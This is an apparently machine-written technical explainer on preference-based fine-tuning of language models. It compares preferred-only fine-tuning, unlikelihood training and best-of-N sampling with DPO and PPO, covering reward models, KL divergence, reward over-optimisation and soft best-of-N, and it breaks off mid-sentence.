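# Simple baselines for preference-based fine-tuning of language models: their strengths and limits

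## Preference data, the reference model and the three baselines

Preference-based fine-tuning trains a language model on comparisons between responses. A person or another language model compares two candidate responses to a prompt and marks the better one. Training on many such judgements makes responses like the preferred ones more probable. This stage normally follows pretraining on a large body of text and supervised fine-tuning, in which the model learns to reproduce example answers. Lambert (2025), in *Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback*, writes that it mostly changes the model's style, with a smaller gain in capabilities.

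The two best-known methods are fairly elaborate. In proximal policy optimisation (PPO), a reinforcement-learning algorithm, developers first train a reward model to give responses a numerical score, then adjust the language model so that its responses score higher. *Direct Preference Optimization* (Rafailov, Sharma and colleagues, 2023) introduced direct preference optimisation (DPO), which drops the separate reward model and trains on the comparisons directly. *When Data is the Algorithm* (2025) calls DPO the most widely adopted approach of its kind. Three simpler methods use the same comparisons. Developers can fine-tune the model on the preferred responses alone, also train it to make the rejected ones less likely (unlikelihood training), or leave the model unchanged, draw several responses to each prompt and return the one with the highest score (best-of-N sampling). How close these three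 come to DPO and PPO, and where they fail, depends on a few quantities that all five methods share.

### Preference pairs and the reference model

A preference pair consists of a prompt $x$, a preferred response $y_w$ and a rejected response $y_l$ (the subscripts stand for "win" and "lose"). In the simplest case, developers take a model that has already gone through supervised fine-tuning, sample two of its responses to each prompt, and ask a labeller to choose between them. This model is the reference model, written $\pi_{\text{ref}}$. Developers then train a copy of it and keep the original frozen to measure how far the copy has moved from it.

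A single prompt can yield several preference pairs. For a task on film reviews, Rafailov and colleagues sampled four continuations of each opening and formed all six possible pairs. The responses can also come from models other than the reference model. According to Lambert, most popular preference datasets are now synthetic, with a strong model rating the outputs of other models. The dataset for Tülu 3, an open model from 2024, included some responses from the model being trained. For Olmo 3 and SmolLM 3, a year later, the developers took every preferred response from a 32-billion-parameter Qwen model and every rejected response from a 0.6-billion-parameter one.

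The responses in such pairs may be ones the reference model would hardly ever produce. When the model that wrote them is unavailable, Rafailov and colleagues partly address this by first fine-tuning on the preferred responses and using the result as the reference model. Preferred-only fine-tuning can therefore be either an alternative to DPO or its first step, which matters when reading comparisons between the two.

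*Large Language Model Post-Training* (Zhao, Wang and colleagues, 2026) calls learning on-policy when the current model has just generated the responses, and off-policy when they come from outside it. PPO is on-policy, while preferred-only fine-tuning, unlikelihood training and the usual form of DPO are off-policy. Even pairs generated by the reference model become off-policy as training moves the model away from the distribution that produced them.

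### A model with three responses

Real models can produce too many responses for us to compute most of the relevant quantities exactly. Suppose there is one prompt and the reference model can give only three responses, A, B and C. C always beats A and B, and B always beats A. When a response is compared with itself, the tie counts as half a win.

| Response | Probability under the reference model | Chance of beating a fresh reference sample |
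|---|---|---|
| A | 0.5 | 0.25 |
| B | 0.3 | 0.65 |
| C | 0.2 | 0.90 |

The last column is calculated from the middle one. For example, B is compared with A half the time and wins, and it ties with itself 30% of the time. A tie counts as half a win, so B scores 0.5 + 0.15 = 0.65. The worst answer is also the most common one, so there is plenty of room for improvement.

Win rate is the average of those chances over whatever the trained model actually returns. For a model $\pi$ measured against the reference model it is

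$$\text{WinRate}(\pi)=\mathbb{E}_{x}\;\mathbb{E}_{y\sim\pi,\;y'\sim\pi_{\text{ref}}}\big[P(y\succ y'\mid x)\big],$$

where $y\succ y'$ means that $y$ wins the comparison. In the example this comes to $0.25\,\pi(A)+0.65\,\pi(B)+0.90\,\pi(C)$. The reference model scores exactly 50% against itself. Since the expression is a weighted average, no method whatsoever can exceed 90%, and only a model that always returns C gets there. The missing ten points are the ties that occur when the reference model also happens to return C.

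Zhang and Ranganath (2025), in *Preference learning made easy*, argue for treating win rate as the central measure. They require an evaluation to rise with the probability of winning a comparison and to weight each prompt and response by how often it occurs. They prove that only win rate, or a version of it that first applies an increasing function to each winning probability, meets both requirements. By this standard, a reward model's accuracy on stored pairs is a poor substitute, because the trained model may rarely produce the stored responses. Win rate still depends on the opponent, so a 60% win rate over the reference model is not equivalent to a 60% win rate over human-written answers.

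KL divergence (short for Kullback–Leibler) measures how far the trained model has moved:

$$\mathrm{KL}(\pi\,\|\,\pi_{\text{ref}})=\mathbb{E}_{y\sim\pi}\left[\log\frac{\pi(y\mid x)}{\pi_{\text{ref}}(y\mid x)}\right].$$

The divergence is in nats when the logarithms are natural. A model that always returns C has a divergence of $\log(1/0.2)=\log 5\approx 1.61$ nats from the reference model, and an unchanged model has zero. For real text, the probability of a response is the product of the probabilities of its tokens (the word fragments that the model emits one after another), so its logarithm is a sum over tokens. A divergence of 10 nats over a 100-token response averages only 0.1 nats per token.

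### From labels to a reward model

A label records which response won and nothing about the margin. Getting from labels to a score for single responses takes an assumption about how scores produce wins. The usual choice is the Bradley–Terry model, which Bradley and Terry published in 1952 as a method for paired comparisons. It gives each response a reward $r(x,y)$ and makes the outcome depend only on the difference:

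$$P(y_1\succ y_2\mid x)=\sigma\big(r(x,y_1)-r(x,y_2)\big),\qquad \sigma(z)=\frac{1}{1+e^{-z}}.$$

Equal rewards give an even chance, a lead of 1 gives 73%, and a lead of 2 gives 88%.

Bradley–Terry is a fairly strong assumption. Zhang and Ranganath give an example with three responses, where the first beats the second with probability 0.6 and the second beats the third with probability 0.7. Under Bradley–Terry the odds multiply (1.5 × 2.33 = 3.5), so the first must beat the third with probability 0.778, whatever people in fact prefer. *Beyond Bradley-Terry Models* (2024) points out that the model also can't represent a cycle, in which each of three responses beats the next. Even without a cycle, the model can only approach a preference in which one response always beats another, because that would require an infinite difference in reward.

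To fit a reward model, developers typically take a language model and add a small layer that turns its internal state at the last token into a single number. They then adjust the parameters $\phi$ to minimise

$$\mathcal{L}_R(\phi)=-\mathbb{E}_{(x,y_w,y_l)}\Big[\log\sigma\big(r_\phi(x,y_w)-r_\phi(x,y_l)\big)\Big].$$

*From Approximation to Emergence* (2026) describes this as logistic regression on reward differences. The loss is 0.69 for a pair with equal scores, 0.13 when the preferred response leads by 2, and 2.13 when it trails by 2. If the labels never disagree, as with B and C, widening the gap always lowers the loss, so the gap stays finite only because training ends or a penalty is added. Lambert notes that developers usually train a reward model for just one pass through the data, to avoid overfitting.

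Adding the same constant to the score of every response to a prompt doesn't change the differences between scores, so it doesn't change the loss either. A reward of 3.2 is therefore meaningless by itself. Sun (2024), in *Rethinking Bradley-Terry Models in Preference-Based Reward Modeling*, goes further and argues that a reward model only needs to put responses in the right order. This is true for best-of-N sampling, which uses only the order to pick the top response, but PPO's objective also depends on the size of the gaps between scores.

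### The objective that PPO and DPO share

PPO and DPO both aim at the model that maximises expected reward minus a charge for distance from the reference model:

$$\max_{\pi}\;\mathbb{E}_{x,\,y\sim\pi}\big[r(x,y)\big]-\beta\,\mathrm{KL}\big(\pi\,\|\,\pi_{\text{ref}}\big).$$

The constant $\beta$ sets the penalty for each nat of divergence from the reference model. Rafailov and colleagues include this penalty because the reward model is accurate only on responses similar to those it was trained on, and because without the penalty the language model can collapse onto a single high-scoring answer. PPO works towards the maximum by trial and error. The current model generates responses, each response is scored as its reward minus $\beta$ times its log-probability ratio against the reference model, and the update makes the higher-scoring responses more likely.

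The maximum also has an exact formula. For a given prompt, define

$$\pi^*(y\mid x)=\frac{1}{Z(x)}\,\pi_{\text{ref}}(y\mid x)\,e^{r(x,y)/\beta},\qquad Z(x)=\sum_{y}\pi_{\text{ref}}(y\mid x)\,e^{r(x,y)/\beta}.$$

$Z$ is just the total that makes the probabilities sum to one. Substituting $r=\beta\log(\pi^*/\pi_{\text{ref}})+\beta\log Z$ into the objective and collecting terms turns it into

$$\beta\log Z(x)-\beta\,\mathrm{KL}\big(\pi\,\|\,\pi^*\big).$$

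$Z$ does not depend on $\pi$, and a KL divergence is never negative and equals zero only when the two distributions are the same. So the best model is $\pi^*$, which is the reference model with each response's probability multiplied by $e^{r/\beta}$ and then rescaled.

Suppose that a reward model scores A, B and C at 0, 1 and 2, where the order is right but the gaps are arbitrary. With $\beta=1$, the optimal probabilities are 0.18, 0.29 and 0.53, which give a win rate of 71% and a KL divergence of 0.32 nats from the reference model. Halving $\beta$ changes the probabilities to 0.04, 0.16 and 0.80, and raises the win rate to 84% and the divergence to 0.92 nats. As $\beta$ approaches zero, the win rate approaches its 90% ceiling and the divergence approaches 1.61 nats. Gap sizes matter here because doubling all the rewards has the same effect as halving $\beta$. If a reward model stretched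 some gaps and shrank others, the optimal probabilities would change in a way that no choice of $\beta$ could undo.

### The DPO loss and its gradient

For a real language model nobody can compute $Z$, because the sum runs over every possible response. DPO gets around this by reading the formula backwards. Every model is the optimum for some reward, namely $\beta\log(\pi/\pi_{\text{ref}})$ plus a term in $Z$ that is the same for all responses to the prompt. Bradley–Terry looks only at differences, so that term cancels. Rafailov and colleagues could therefore put the language model itself, with parameters $\theta$, into the reward-model loss:

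$$\mathcal{L}_{\text{DPO}}(\theta)=-\mathbb{E}_{(x,y_w,y_l)}\left[\log\sigma\big(\hat r_\theta(x,y_w)-\hat r_\theta(x,y_l)\big)\right],\qquad \hat r_\theta(x,y)=\beta\log\frac{\pi_\theta(y\mid x)}{\pi_{\text{ref}}(y\mid x)}.$$

The quantity $\hat r_\theta$ is the implicit reward: how much more probable the response has become than it was under the reference model, in units of $\beta$. The gradient of the loss is

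$$\nabla_\theta\mathcal{L}_{\text{DPO}}=-\beta\,\mathbb{E}\Big[\sigma\big(\hat r_\theta(x,y_l)-\hat r_\theta(x,y_w)\big)\,\big(\nabla_\theta\log\pi_\theta(y_w\mid x)-\nabla_\theta\log\pi_\theta(y_l\mid x)\big)\Big].$$

The second bracket raises the probability of the preferred response and lowers that of the rejected one. The lowering is a negative gradient, which is any part of an update that makes particular responses less likely. The factor in front of the bracket is a weight, which is 0.5 for every pair at the start of training, when both implicit rewards are zero. It falls to 0.12 when the preferred response's implicit reward is higher by 2, and rises to 0.88 when it is lower by 2. Pairs that the model already orders correctly therefore have less influence on training as their lead grows. This influence declines slowly, because with $\beta=0.1$, the default in the original DPO experiments,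 a lead of 2 means that the log-probability gap between the two responses has widened by 20 nats. An appendix of the DPO paper prints the terms inside this weight in reverse order, but the main text and the derivation in Lambert have them right.

Although DPO and PPO share an optimum, a lower DPO loss does not always mean a better model. Zhang and Ranganath show that the loss can improve while the win rate falls, because fixed pairs contain no information about responses outside them. In the three-response model, suppose that the dataset contains only pairs of A and B, and that training moves the probabilities of A, B and C from 0.5, 0.3 and 0.2 to 0.60, 0.39 and 0.01. The loss is lower because B has become more likely relative to A, but the win rate has dropped from 50% to 41% because C has almost vanished.

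### The three baselines

Set beside DPO and PPO, each of the simple methods leaves out an identifiable piece of machinery.

| Method | What it learns from | Changes the model's weights? | Negative gradient? | When it spends its computation |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Preferred-only fine-tuning | Preferred responses only | Yes | No | In training |
| Unlikelihood training | Both responses of each pair | Yes | Yes, at a fixed strength | In training |
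| Best-of-N sampling | A reward model fitted to the pairs | No | No | In fitting the reward model, then N samples for every prompt |
| DPO | Both responses, compared with the reference model | Yes | Yes, fading as pairs come into order | In training |
| PPO | A reward model and fresh samples | Yes | Yes, for samples that score below expectation | In fitting the reward model, then in sampling and training |

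Preferred-only fine-tuning, also called Preferred-FT, Pref-FT or Binary FeedME, is ordinary supervised training on $y_w$ that ignores the rejected responses. Raising the probability of the preferred responses takes probability from other responses, because the total must stay at one, but no term in the loss specifically penalizes any of them. If DPO cannot beat this method on the same pairs, its use of the rejected responses has not improved the result.

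Welleck and colleagues devised unlikelihood training in 2019 for text generation in general. The version that Rafailov and colleagues tested maximises $\log\pi_\theta(y_w\mid x)-\alpha\log\pi_\theta(y_l\mid x)$, with $\alpha$ between 0 and 1. Its update points in nearly the same directions as DPO's, but it lacks DPO's reference model and shrinking weight. Comparing the two methods therefore tests whether those parts are necessary.

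Best-of-N sampling applies the reward model directly to samples from the reference model, without reinforcement learning. Rafailov and colleagues value it because it separates the quality of the reward model from the quality of PPO's optimisation, but they consider it impractical because each query needs N responses. When PPO does worse than best-of-N with the same reward model, the problem is probably in the optimisation.

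An elaborate method must beat the simple ones to show its worth, and theory is a weak guide to whether it will. Zhang and Ranganath rank reinforcement learning above DPO and DPO above preferred-only fine-tuning by the properties of their objectives, but find the reverse order for ease of optimisation. Claimed improvements have also had mixed results in controlled comparisons. In *Do Post-Training Algorithms Actually Differ?*, Li (2026) compared 20 versions of DPO, including the plain one, by using each to train a 1.5-billion-parameter model five times on school-level mathematics problems. After a correction for the number of comparisons, no version significantly beat plain DPO, and one, SimPO, was significantly worse by 11.5 percentage points. With only five runs per version, even the top version's lead of about four points was not significant, so the study could have missed modest real gains.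 *Small-Margin Preferences Still Matter* (2026) likewise reports that many variants fail to beat plain DPO on two larger models, though its own new method does.

In the same experiments by Li, whether supervised fine-tuning or DPO did better depended on model size. Supervised fine-tuning scored 54.4% to DPO's 49.1% at 1.5 billion parameters, but 76.4% to DPO's 83.9% at 7 billion, barely above the model's score of 75.8% before this training. The supervised model learned from the dataset's own correct solutions, whereas DPO learned from pairs that the models had generated, so the results do not show how well fine-tuning on only the preferred responses from those pairs would have worked.

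## Best-of-N sampling

Best-of-N sampling draws N independent responses to each prompt from the reference model and returns the one the reward model scores highest. When people's preferences change, developers need to update only the reward model. *Evaluation of Best-of-N Sampling Strategies for Language Model Alignment* (2025) describes this as an advantage over methods that retrain the language model. Developers can also train a model on the selected responses to avoid generating N responses for every answer.

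### Win rate and divergence with a perfect scorer

If the scorer always ranks responses correctly and no two responses tie, best-of-N has a win rate of N/(N + 1) over the reference model. Each comparison uses N + 1 responses drawn from the reference model, N for best-of-N and one as the opponent. They all come from the same distribution, so each is equally likely to be the best. Best-of-N loses only when the opponent is the best, which has probability 1/(N + 1).

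The KL divergence takes a little more work. Let $u$ be the rank of a response, meaning its chance of beating a fresh sample from the reference model. Among the reference model's own responses, $u$ is spread evenly between 0 and 1, because a tenth of them fall in the top tenth, and so on. The best of N responses has a rank below $u$ only if all N do, which has probability $u^N$. Its density is therefore $Nu^{N-1}$, where the reference model's density is 1. Putting this ratio into the definition of KL divergence gives

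$$\mathrm{KL}=\int_0^1 Nu^{N-1}\big[\log N+(N-1)\log u\big]\,du=\log N-\frac{N-1}{N},$$

because the average of $\log u$ under this density is $-1/N$. The average of $u$ itself is N/(N + 1), which is the win rate again.

| N | Win rate over the reference model | KL divergence (nats) |
|---|---|---|
| 2 | 66.7% | 0.19 |
| 4 | 80.0% | 0.64 |
| 16 | 94.1% | 1.84 |
| 128 | 99.2% | 3.86 |

Once N is large, each doubling roughly halves the remaining losses and adds about 0.69 nats of KL divergence. Going from 16 samples to 128 takes eight times as much generation and raises the win rate by five percentage points.

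With a perfect scorer, best-of-N's win rate against ordinary responses from the same model doesn't depend on the model or the task. Best-of-4 wins 80% of these comparisons whether the model is weak or strong. If the model's responses to a prompt are all about equally good, an 80% win rate can therefore reflect only a tiny improvement.

### Why the KL formula is only an upper bound

The derivation treats ranks as continuous, but a language model produces discrete strings and can produce the same one twice. Beirami, Agarwal and colleagues (2025), in *Theoretical Guarantees on the Best-of-n Alignment Policy*, give the exact distribution for that case. Let $F(y)$ be the chance that a reference sample scores no higher than $y$, and $F^-(y)$ the chance that it scores strictly lower. If different responses always have different scores, best-of-N returns $y$ with probability

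$$\pi^{(N)}(y\mid x)=F(y)^N-F^-(y)^N.$$

In the example with three responses, the reference model gives A, B and C probabilities of 0.5, 0.3 and 0.2. Best-of-2 returns A only if both samples are A, which has probability 0.5² = 0.25. It returns A or B only if neither sample is C, which has probability 0.8² = 0.64. B therefore has probability 0.64 − 0.25 = 0.39, and C has probability 1 − 0.64 = 0.36.

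| N | A | B | C | Win rate | KL divergence | KL by the formula |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2 | 0.25 | 0.39 | 0.36 | 64% | 0.14 | 0.19 |
| 4 | 0.06 | 0.35 | 0.59 | 77% | 0.56 | 0.64 |
| 16 | 0.00 | 0.03 | 0.97 | 89% | 1.47 | 1.84 |
| 128 | 0.00 | 0.00 | 1.00 | 90% | 1.61 | 3.86 |

Beirami and colleagues prove that the formula, which many papers had used as an exact value, is an upper bound for every prompt and every N. Response C, which occupies all the ranks from 0.8 to 1, shows why. The continuous calculation distinguishes between those ranks and counts the extra concentration near 1 as divergence, but they all yield the same text. Merging them removes that part of the divergence.

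The formula's error depends on how likely individual responses are. If no response has a probability above $\delta$, the formula is too high by at most $2N(N-1)\delta$. With $\delta$ at one in a million and N at 128, this comes to 0.03 nats. When the best response is fairly common, the error grows without limit as N increases. For a model with two equally likely responses, the divergence can never exceed $\log 2\approx0.69$ nats, but the formula keeps rising with N. In tests with a 9-billion-parameter Gemma model, Beirami and colleagues found the formula loose even at about 20 samples for prompts with little variety in their answers, such as a question about the capital of France. Published graphs that plot best-of-N's win rate against the formula are thus conservative, because the true divergence is no higher than the formula's value.

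N/(N + 1) is also only an upper bound on the win rate, because a tie counts as half a win. As N grows, the gap between this bound and the actual win rate approaches half the reference model's probability of the best response. For C, the gap approaches 0.1, which gives the 90% ceiling.

### How close this comes to the best possible trade-off

Best-of-N spends divergence to buy wins, and it could in principle be a wasteful way of doing so. Gui, Gârbacea and Veitch (2024), in *BoNBoN Alignment for Large Language Models and the Sweetness of Best-of-n Sampling*, worked out the highest win rate that any model can reach at a given KL divergence. Since the win rate is the average of $u$, the problem is the objective shared by PPO and DPO with the rank $u$ in place of the reward. The solution has the same form as before: multiply each response's reference probability by $e^{cu}$ and rescale, where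 a larger constant $c$ allows more divergence. For continuous ranks, its win rate $W$ and divergence are

$$W=\frac{1}{1-e^{-c}}-\frac1c,\qquad \mathrm{KL}=cW-\log\frac{e^c-1}{c}.$$

Best-of-4 has a divergence of 0.636 nats and wins 80.0% of comparisons. At the same divergence, $c$ is about 4.92 and the optimal model wins 80.4%. The gap is widest at N = 2, where the optimal model wins 67.6% and best-of-2 wins 66.7%, and it shrinks as N grows. The win rates are close because best-of-N multiplies the reference density by $Nu^{N-1}$, and near the top of the ranking $u^{N-1}$ nearly equals $e^{(N-1)(u-1)}$. The two functions differ mainly for poor responses, which both methods rarely produce.

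Gui and colleagues assume that there are many possible responses and that none dominates. The result also nearly holds in the three-response model, which badly violates this assumption. At a divergence of 0.56 nats in that model, best-of-4 has a win rate of 77.3%, compared with 77.4% for the optimal tilt of the ranks.

An alternative to best-of-N is to keep drawing until a response passes a fixed score. If a share $w$ of responses would pass, this takes $1/w$ draws on average, has a divergence of $\log(1/w)$ and wins with probability $1-w/2$. At a divergence of 0.636 nats, it wins only 73.5% of comparisons, fewer than best-of-N does. With an average of four draws, however, it wins 87.5%, well above best-of-4. Beirami and colleagues conclude that the threshold method raises reward more for a given amount of computation, while best-of-N is better at limiting divergence.

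The "near-optimal" result is limited in two ways. First, KL divergence only roughly measures what developers want to preserve, and Gui and colleagues found large differences in response length that estimated KL did not reflect. Second, the result concerns win rate, and best-of-N can look much worse if the size of the reward matters. *Soft Best-of-n Sampling for Model Alignment* (2025) gives an example in which the highest-reward response is rare. The three possible responses have probabilities 0.75, 0.20 and 0.05 and rewards 0.016, 0.164 and 0.820. Best-of-4 earns an average reward of 0.24 at a divergence of 0.42 nats, while the model that maximises expected reward at that divergence earns 0.32. Yet best-of-4 wins 72% of comparisons with the reference model, compared with 67% for the reward-maximising model. Win rate is arguably the fairer measure here because preference pairs do not record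 the size of rewards, but someone who trusts the reward scale could reasonably disagree.

### Selecting with a learned reward model

Everything so far assumed a perfect scorer. But a learned reward model makes mistakes, and because best-of-N selects the highest-scoring response, it favors responses that the model overrates.

Suppose the reference model also produces a fourth response, D, which is worse than A, 1% of the time (taking that 1% from C). The reward model ranks A, B and C correctly but scores D above all of them. It is still accurate by the usual test, since it orders about 97% of pairs of different responses correctly. Best-of-N returns D whenever D appears among the samples, which has probability $1-0.99^N$. The win rate climbs from 50% to 63% at N = 2, 74% at N = 4 and 79% at N = 8, then drops to 76% at N = 16, 48% at N = 64 and 25% at N = 128. The reward model's score rises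 throughout, so at large N a higher score goes with a lower true reward, which is called over-optimisation.

Measuring the effect on real text would require many human judgements at every value of N. In *Scaling Laws for Reward Model Overoptimization*, Gao, Schulman and Hilton (2022) used a reward model with 6 billion parameters as the ground truth in place of human judges. This "gold" model labelled 100,000 pairs of responses, always marking the one it scored higher as preferred. The team set aside 10% of the pairs for validation and used the rest to train smaller "proxy" reward models, with between 3 million and 3 billion parameters. They then optimised a 1.2-billion-parameter language model against each proxy and could grade every result with the gold model. *Reward Model Ensembles Help Mitigate Overoptimization* (2023) explains the difference in size between the gold and proxy models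 as a way to imitate the real situation, in which human preferences are too complex for a finite network to capture.

For best-of-N, the gold score followed

$$R=\alpha\sqrt{K}-\beta K,$$

where $K$ is the KL divergence by the formula above, and $\alpha$ and $\beta$ depend on the proxy (this $\beta$ is unrelated to the penalty in PPO). The score starts at zero, peaks at $\sqrt K=\alpha/2\beta$ and falls back to zero at twice that value. For illustration, with $\alpha=1$ and $\beta=0.25$ the peak comes at 4 nats, or about 150 samples, and the gain vanishes only at 16 nats, or some 24 million samples. Gao and colleagues chose the curve using data up to N = 1,000 and then tested it on a run up to N = 60,000, about 10 nats, where its prediction held. It is still an empirical fit, and nothing guarantees that it applies to other models.

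If a proxy's score were the true reward plus independent, normally distributed noise, selecting on it would keep increasing the true reward. If the noise varied as much as the reward, for example, half of every gain in the proxy's score would be a gain in the true reward. Because the gold score falls instead, Gao and colleagues infer that either the noise has some other distribution or a different mechanism is at work, such as responses like D whose scores are badly wrong.

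Not all experiments reach the point where performance declines. In Rafailov and colleagues' text tasks, best-of-N performance levelled off at around 64 to 128 samples.

#### The contrast with reinforcement learning

Gao and colleagues also ran PPO against the same proxies. There the gold score followed a different curve,

$$R=\sqrt{K}\,\big(\alpha-\beta\log\sqrt{K}\big),$$

which can't be right very near zero, as they acknowledge, because its slope there is infinite. PPO used far more divergence than best-of-N, both to reach its peak and to decline from it. They suggest that best-of-N searches close to the original model, so its divergence grows only with the logarithm of N, while each PPO update starts from the model that the previous update produced.

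Divergence in nats is therefore not directly comparable between best-of-N and reinforcement learning. Some changes to a model increase divergence without affecting reward, and reinforcement learning may make more of them. When Gao and colleagues compared the methods at equal proxy scores instead, the results looked much more alike. PPO initially had a larger gap between proxy and gold scores, but its gold score later peaked higher than best-of-N's.

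So best-of-N was more efficient in nats but not better by true reward. The PPO runs in this comparison used no KL penalty. Adding one did not improve the gold score at any given KL divergence and had much the same effect as stopping training earlier, though Gao and colleagues warn that this finding could be sensitive to training settings.

#### How much optimisation the data can support

Better proxy reward models postpone the decline. In the same study, reward models trained on fewer than about 2,000 comparisons barely beat chance. Above that threshold, more data helped at every model size, but the team found no simple law for how much. Training for one pass on four times as many comparisons also helped, whereas repeating the same comparisons four times did not.

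Aouad, El Gadarri and Farias (2026) fill this gap with a larger version of the experiment in *Revisiting scaling laws for reward optimization*. Their gold model has 70 billion parameters, and their proxies have between 0.6 and 4 billion. They sampled 600 responses to each of 1,000 prompts, paired them into up to 300,000 comparisons, and evaluated best-of-N with up to 8,192 samples on 128 new prompts. For each amount of data, they recorded the highest gold score at any N.

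Their theory treats the true rewards of responses as independent draws from a normal distribution with standard deviation $\sigma$. Given M comparisons and a divergence of at most K, the average gain over the reference model cannot exceed

$$\sigma\sqrt{2\min\{K,\ \log(1+2pM)\}},$$

where $p$ is the share of all responses that are relevant to a given prompt. The two limits have separate explanations. A model can only gain so much reward per nat, which gives the term in K. And M comparisons involve at most 2M responses, so nobody can do better than to pick the best of the roughly 2pM that are relevant, and the expected maximum of that many normal draws grows like the square root of the logarithm of their number.

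The peak gold scores matched this prediction well. For the 0.6-billion-parameter proxy, a straight line in $\sqrt{\log M}$ explained 99.2% of the variation, compared with 57% for a line in $M$. A line in $\log M$ explained 99.0%, and the experiment could not distinguish it from the square-root form for this proxy. With the larger proxies and noise-free labels, the square-root form fitted significantly better. The pattern held when Aouad and colleagues added enough noise to change a third of the labels, and when they replaced best-of-N with the exponential tilt that PPO and DPO are meant to produce.

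More labelling therefore raises the ceiling slowly. By the formula, increasing M from 600 to 300,000 comparisons raises it by only about 40%. The safe amount of optimisation also depends on the data, since K should grow in line with $\log(pM)$. Best-of-N has a divergence of about $\log N-1$, so N can grow at most roughly in proportion to the number of relevant comparisons before the data becomes the limit. Developers can't use this to calculate N, because $p$ is a stylised quantity that they can't observe. The gold model is also not a human judge, and Aouad and colleagues leave a test with human preferences to future work.

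### Coverage and why a large N fails

Huang, Block and colleagues (2025), in *Is Best-of-N the Best of Them?*, ask how much reward a selection method must lose when its scorer is imperfect. They describe the scorer by its mean squared error on the reference model's own responses,

$$\varepsilon^2=\mathbb{E}_{y\sim\pi_{\text{ref}}}\big[(\hat r(x,y)-r^*(x,y))^2\big],$$

where $\hat r$ is the learned reward and $r^*$ the true one. They describe the reference model by its coverage of some better model $\pi^*$ that one would like to match,

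$$\kappa=\mathbb{E}_{y\sim\pi^*}\left[\frac{\pi^*(y\mid x)}{\pi_{\text{ref}}(y\mid x)}\right].$$

A small $\kappa$ means good coverage. If $\pi^*$ is the reference model itself, $\kappa$ is 1. If $\pi^*$ always returns C in the original three-response example, $\kappa$ is 1/0.2 = 5. If C instead had a probability of one in a million, $\kappa$ would be a million.

Coverage matters because $\varepsilon$ averages the reward model's error over responses the reference model usually writes. A reward model can have a small average error and still be badly wrong about rare responses, which a much better model might need to produce. Huang and colleagues prove that any selection method, however many samples it draws, falls short of $\pi^*$ by at least $\tfrac14\sqrt{\kappa\varepsilon^2}$ in some cases.

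For best-of-N they bound the shortfall, up to a constant factor, by

$$R_{\max}\,\frac{\kappa\log(R_{\max}/\varepsilon)}{N}+\sqrt{N\varepsilon^2},$$

with rewards between 0 and $R_{\max}$ and N large enough relative to $\kappa$. The first term is the risk of not drawing a good response, and it falls as N grows. The second is the cost of the scorer's errors. It rises because best-of-N can make a response up to N times as likely as it was under the reference model, and so can magnify an error on a rare response by the same factor. In the example with response D, suppose that the reward model overrates D by 1 on a scale from 0 to 1 and is exact otherwise. Then $\varepsilon^2=0.01$, and the second term reaches the full length of the scale at N = 100.

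Huang and colleagues show that on some problems with good coverage, best-of-N does lose about as much as the second term. Choosing N to balance the two terms leaves a shortfall proportional to $\varepsilon^{2/3}$, and they prove that no choice of N can guarantee a better rate. The best possible method would achieve a rate of $\varepsilon$. With $\varepsilon=0.01$, and ignoring constants, the shortfall is 0.046 rather than 0.01. A larger N helps find good responses but increases exposure to the scorer's errors, so no single value is best for both. The ideal N also varies from prompt to prompt, and developers can't know it beforehand.

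Best-of-N sampling does better under a stricter condition, which Huang and colleagues call uniform coverage. It limits the *largest* ratio $\pi^*(y)/\pi_{\text{ref}}(y)$ over all responses, not just the average. If the limit is $\kappa_\infty$, the risk of missing a good response shrinks like $e^{-N/\kappa_\infty}$, so a moderate N is enough and the total shortfall is proportional to $\varepsilon$, up to a logarithmic factor. The original three-response example meets this condition with $\kappa_\infty=5$, and the chance of failing to draw C in 16 attempts is under 3%. Questions with a single right answer also meet the condition if the reference model gets them right often enough.

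Their experiments are mostly of this favourable kind. They tested best-of-N with Phi-3-Mini, a small language model, on mathematics and science questions, using each of four reward models to select from 8,192 responses. On GSM8K, a set of school-level maths problems, the weakest reward model lowered accuracy by 5.6% relative to a single sample, while the others raised it by 4.1%, 12.1% and 13.1%. Sampling thousands of responses is thus not harmful in itself, since best-of-N still performed well at an N far beyond normal use when the reward model was good and the answers were checkable.

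### Soft best-of-N and pessimism

One remedy is to stop insisting on the top score. Soft best-of-N draws N responses as before, but then picks one at random, choosing response $i$ with probability

$$\frac{e^{\hat r(y_i)/\lambda}}{\sum_{j=1}^{N}e^{\hat r(y_j)/\lambda}}.$$

In soft best-of-N, the temperature $\lambda$ controls how strongly the choice favours high scores. Near zero, it gives ordinary best-of-N. When it is very large, the choice is practically random, as if the system had drawn only one response. As N grows, the soft version converges to a distribution proportional to $\pi_{\text{ref}}\,e^{\hat r/\lambda}$, whereas ordinary best-of-N keeps becoming more extreme. This distribution is the optimum of the PPO and DPO objectives, with $\lambda$ in place of their penalty $\beta$, so developers can approximate that optimum without training the language model.

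The approximation needs enough samples for the chosen temperature. With rewards between 0 and 1, *Soft Best-of-n Sampling for Model Alignment* proves that the KL divergence between the target and the actual distribution is at most $\sinh^2(1/2\lambda)/N$. This stays below a tolerance $t$ as long as

$$\lambda\ge\frac{1}{\log(1+4Nt)}.$$

For a tolerance of 0.1 nats, 16 samples allow a temperature of 0.50 and 128 samples allow 0.25. Halving the temperature took eight times as many samples, and the number needed grows exponentially as the temperature falls further. The guarantee no longer holds at low temperatures, because the target puts most of its weight on the top response and the samples may not contain it.

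The results above concern how closely the method follows the reward model, which does not help if the reward model is wrong. *Best-of-N through the Smoothing Lens* (Aminian, Shenfeld and colleagues, 2025) analyses that case, assuming that true and learned rewards are bounded and that the reference model covers the responses the tilted distribution favours. Its measure of the reward model's error depends on the temperature. At high temperatures it is close to the mean squared error, while at low temperatures the largest single error dominates. Smoothing makes the method less sensitive to the largest errors, and Aminian and colleagues report, from both theory and experiments, that it helps most when the reward model is poor. However, the theory compares upper bounds on the loss, and a smaller upper bound does not guarantee a smaller loss in each case.

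In the example with response D, suppose the reward model scores A, B, C and D at 0.25, 0.5, 0.75 and 1. With unlimited samples, ordinary best-of-N always returns D and wins almost no comparisons, while soft best-of-N at $\lambda=0.2$ returns D only 10% of the time and wins 68%. No temperature does noticeably better than 68% with unlimited samples, but ordinary best-of-N reaches 79% when N is 8 or 9. Smoothing therefore protects against a badly chosen N here, but choosing N well works better.

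Huang and colleagues have a more basic objection, which is that the exponential target is itself the wrong one. An exponential weight can raise the probability of a rare, overrated response enormously, and they cite earlier work showing that for some problems no strength of KL penalty achieves the best possible rate. Their own method, which they call inference-time pessimism, replaces the KL penalty with one based on the chi-squared divergence, which averages the square of how far each probability ratio departs from 1. The resulting target is

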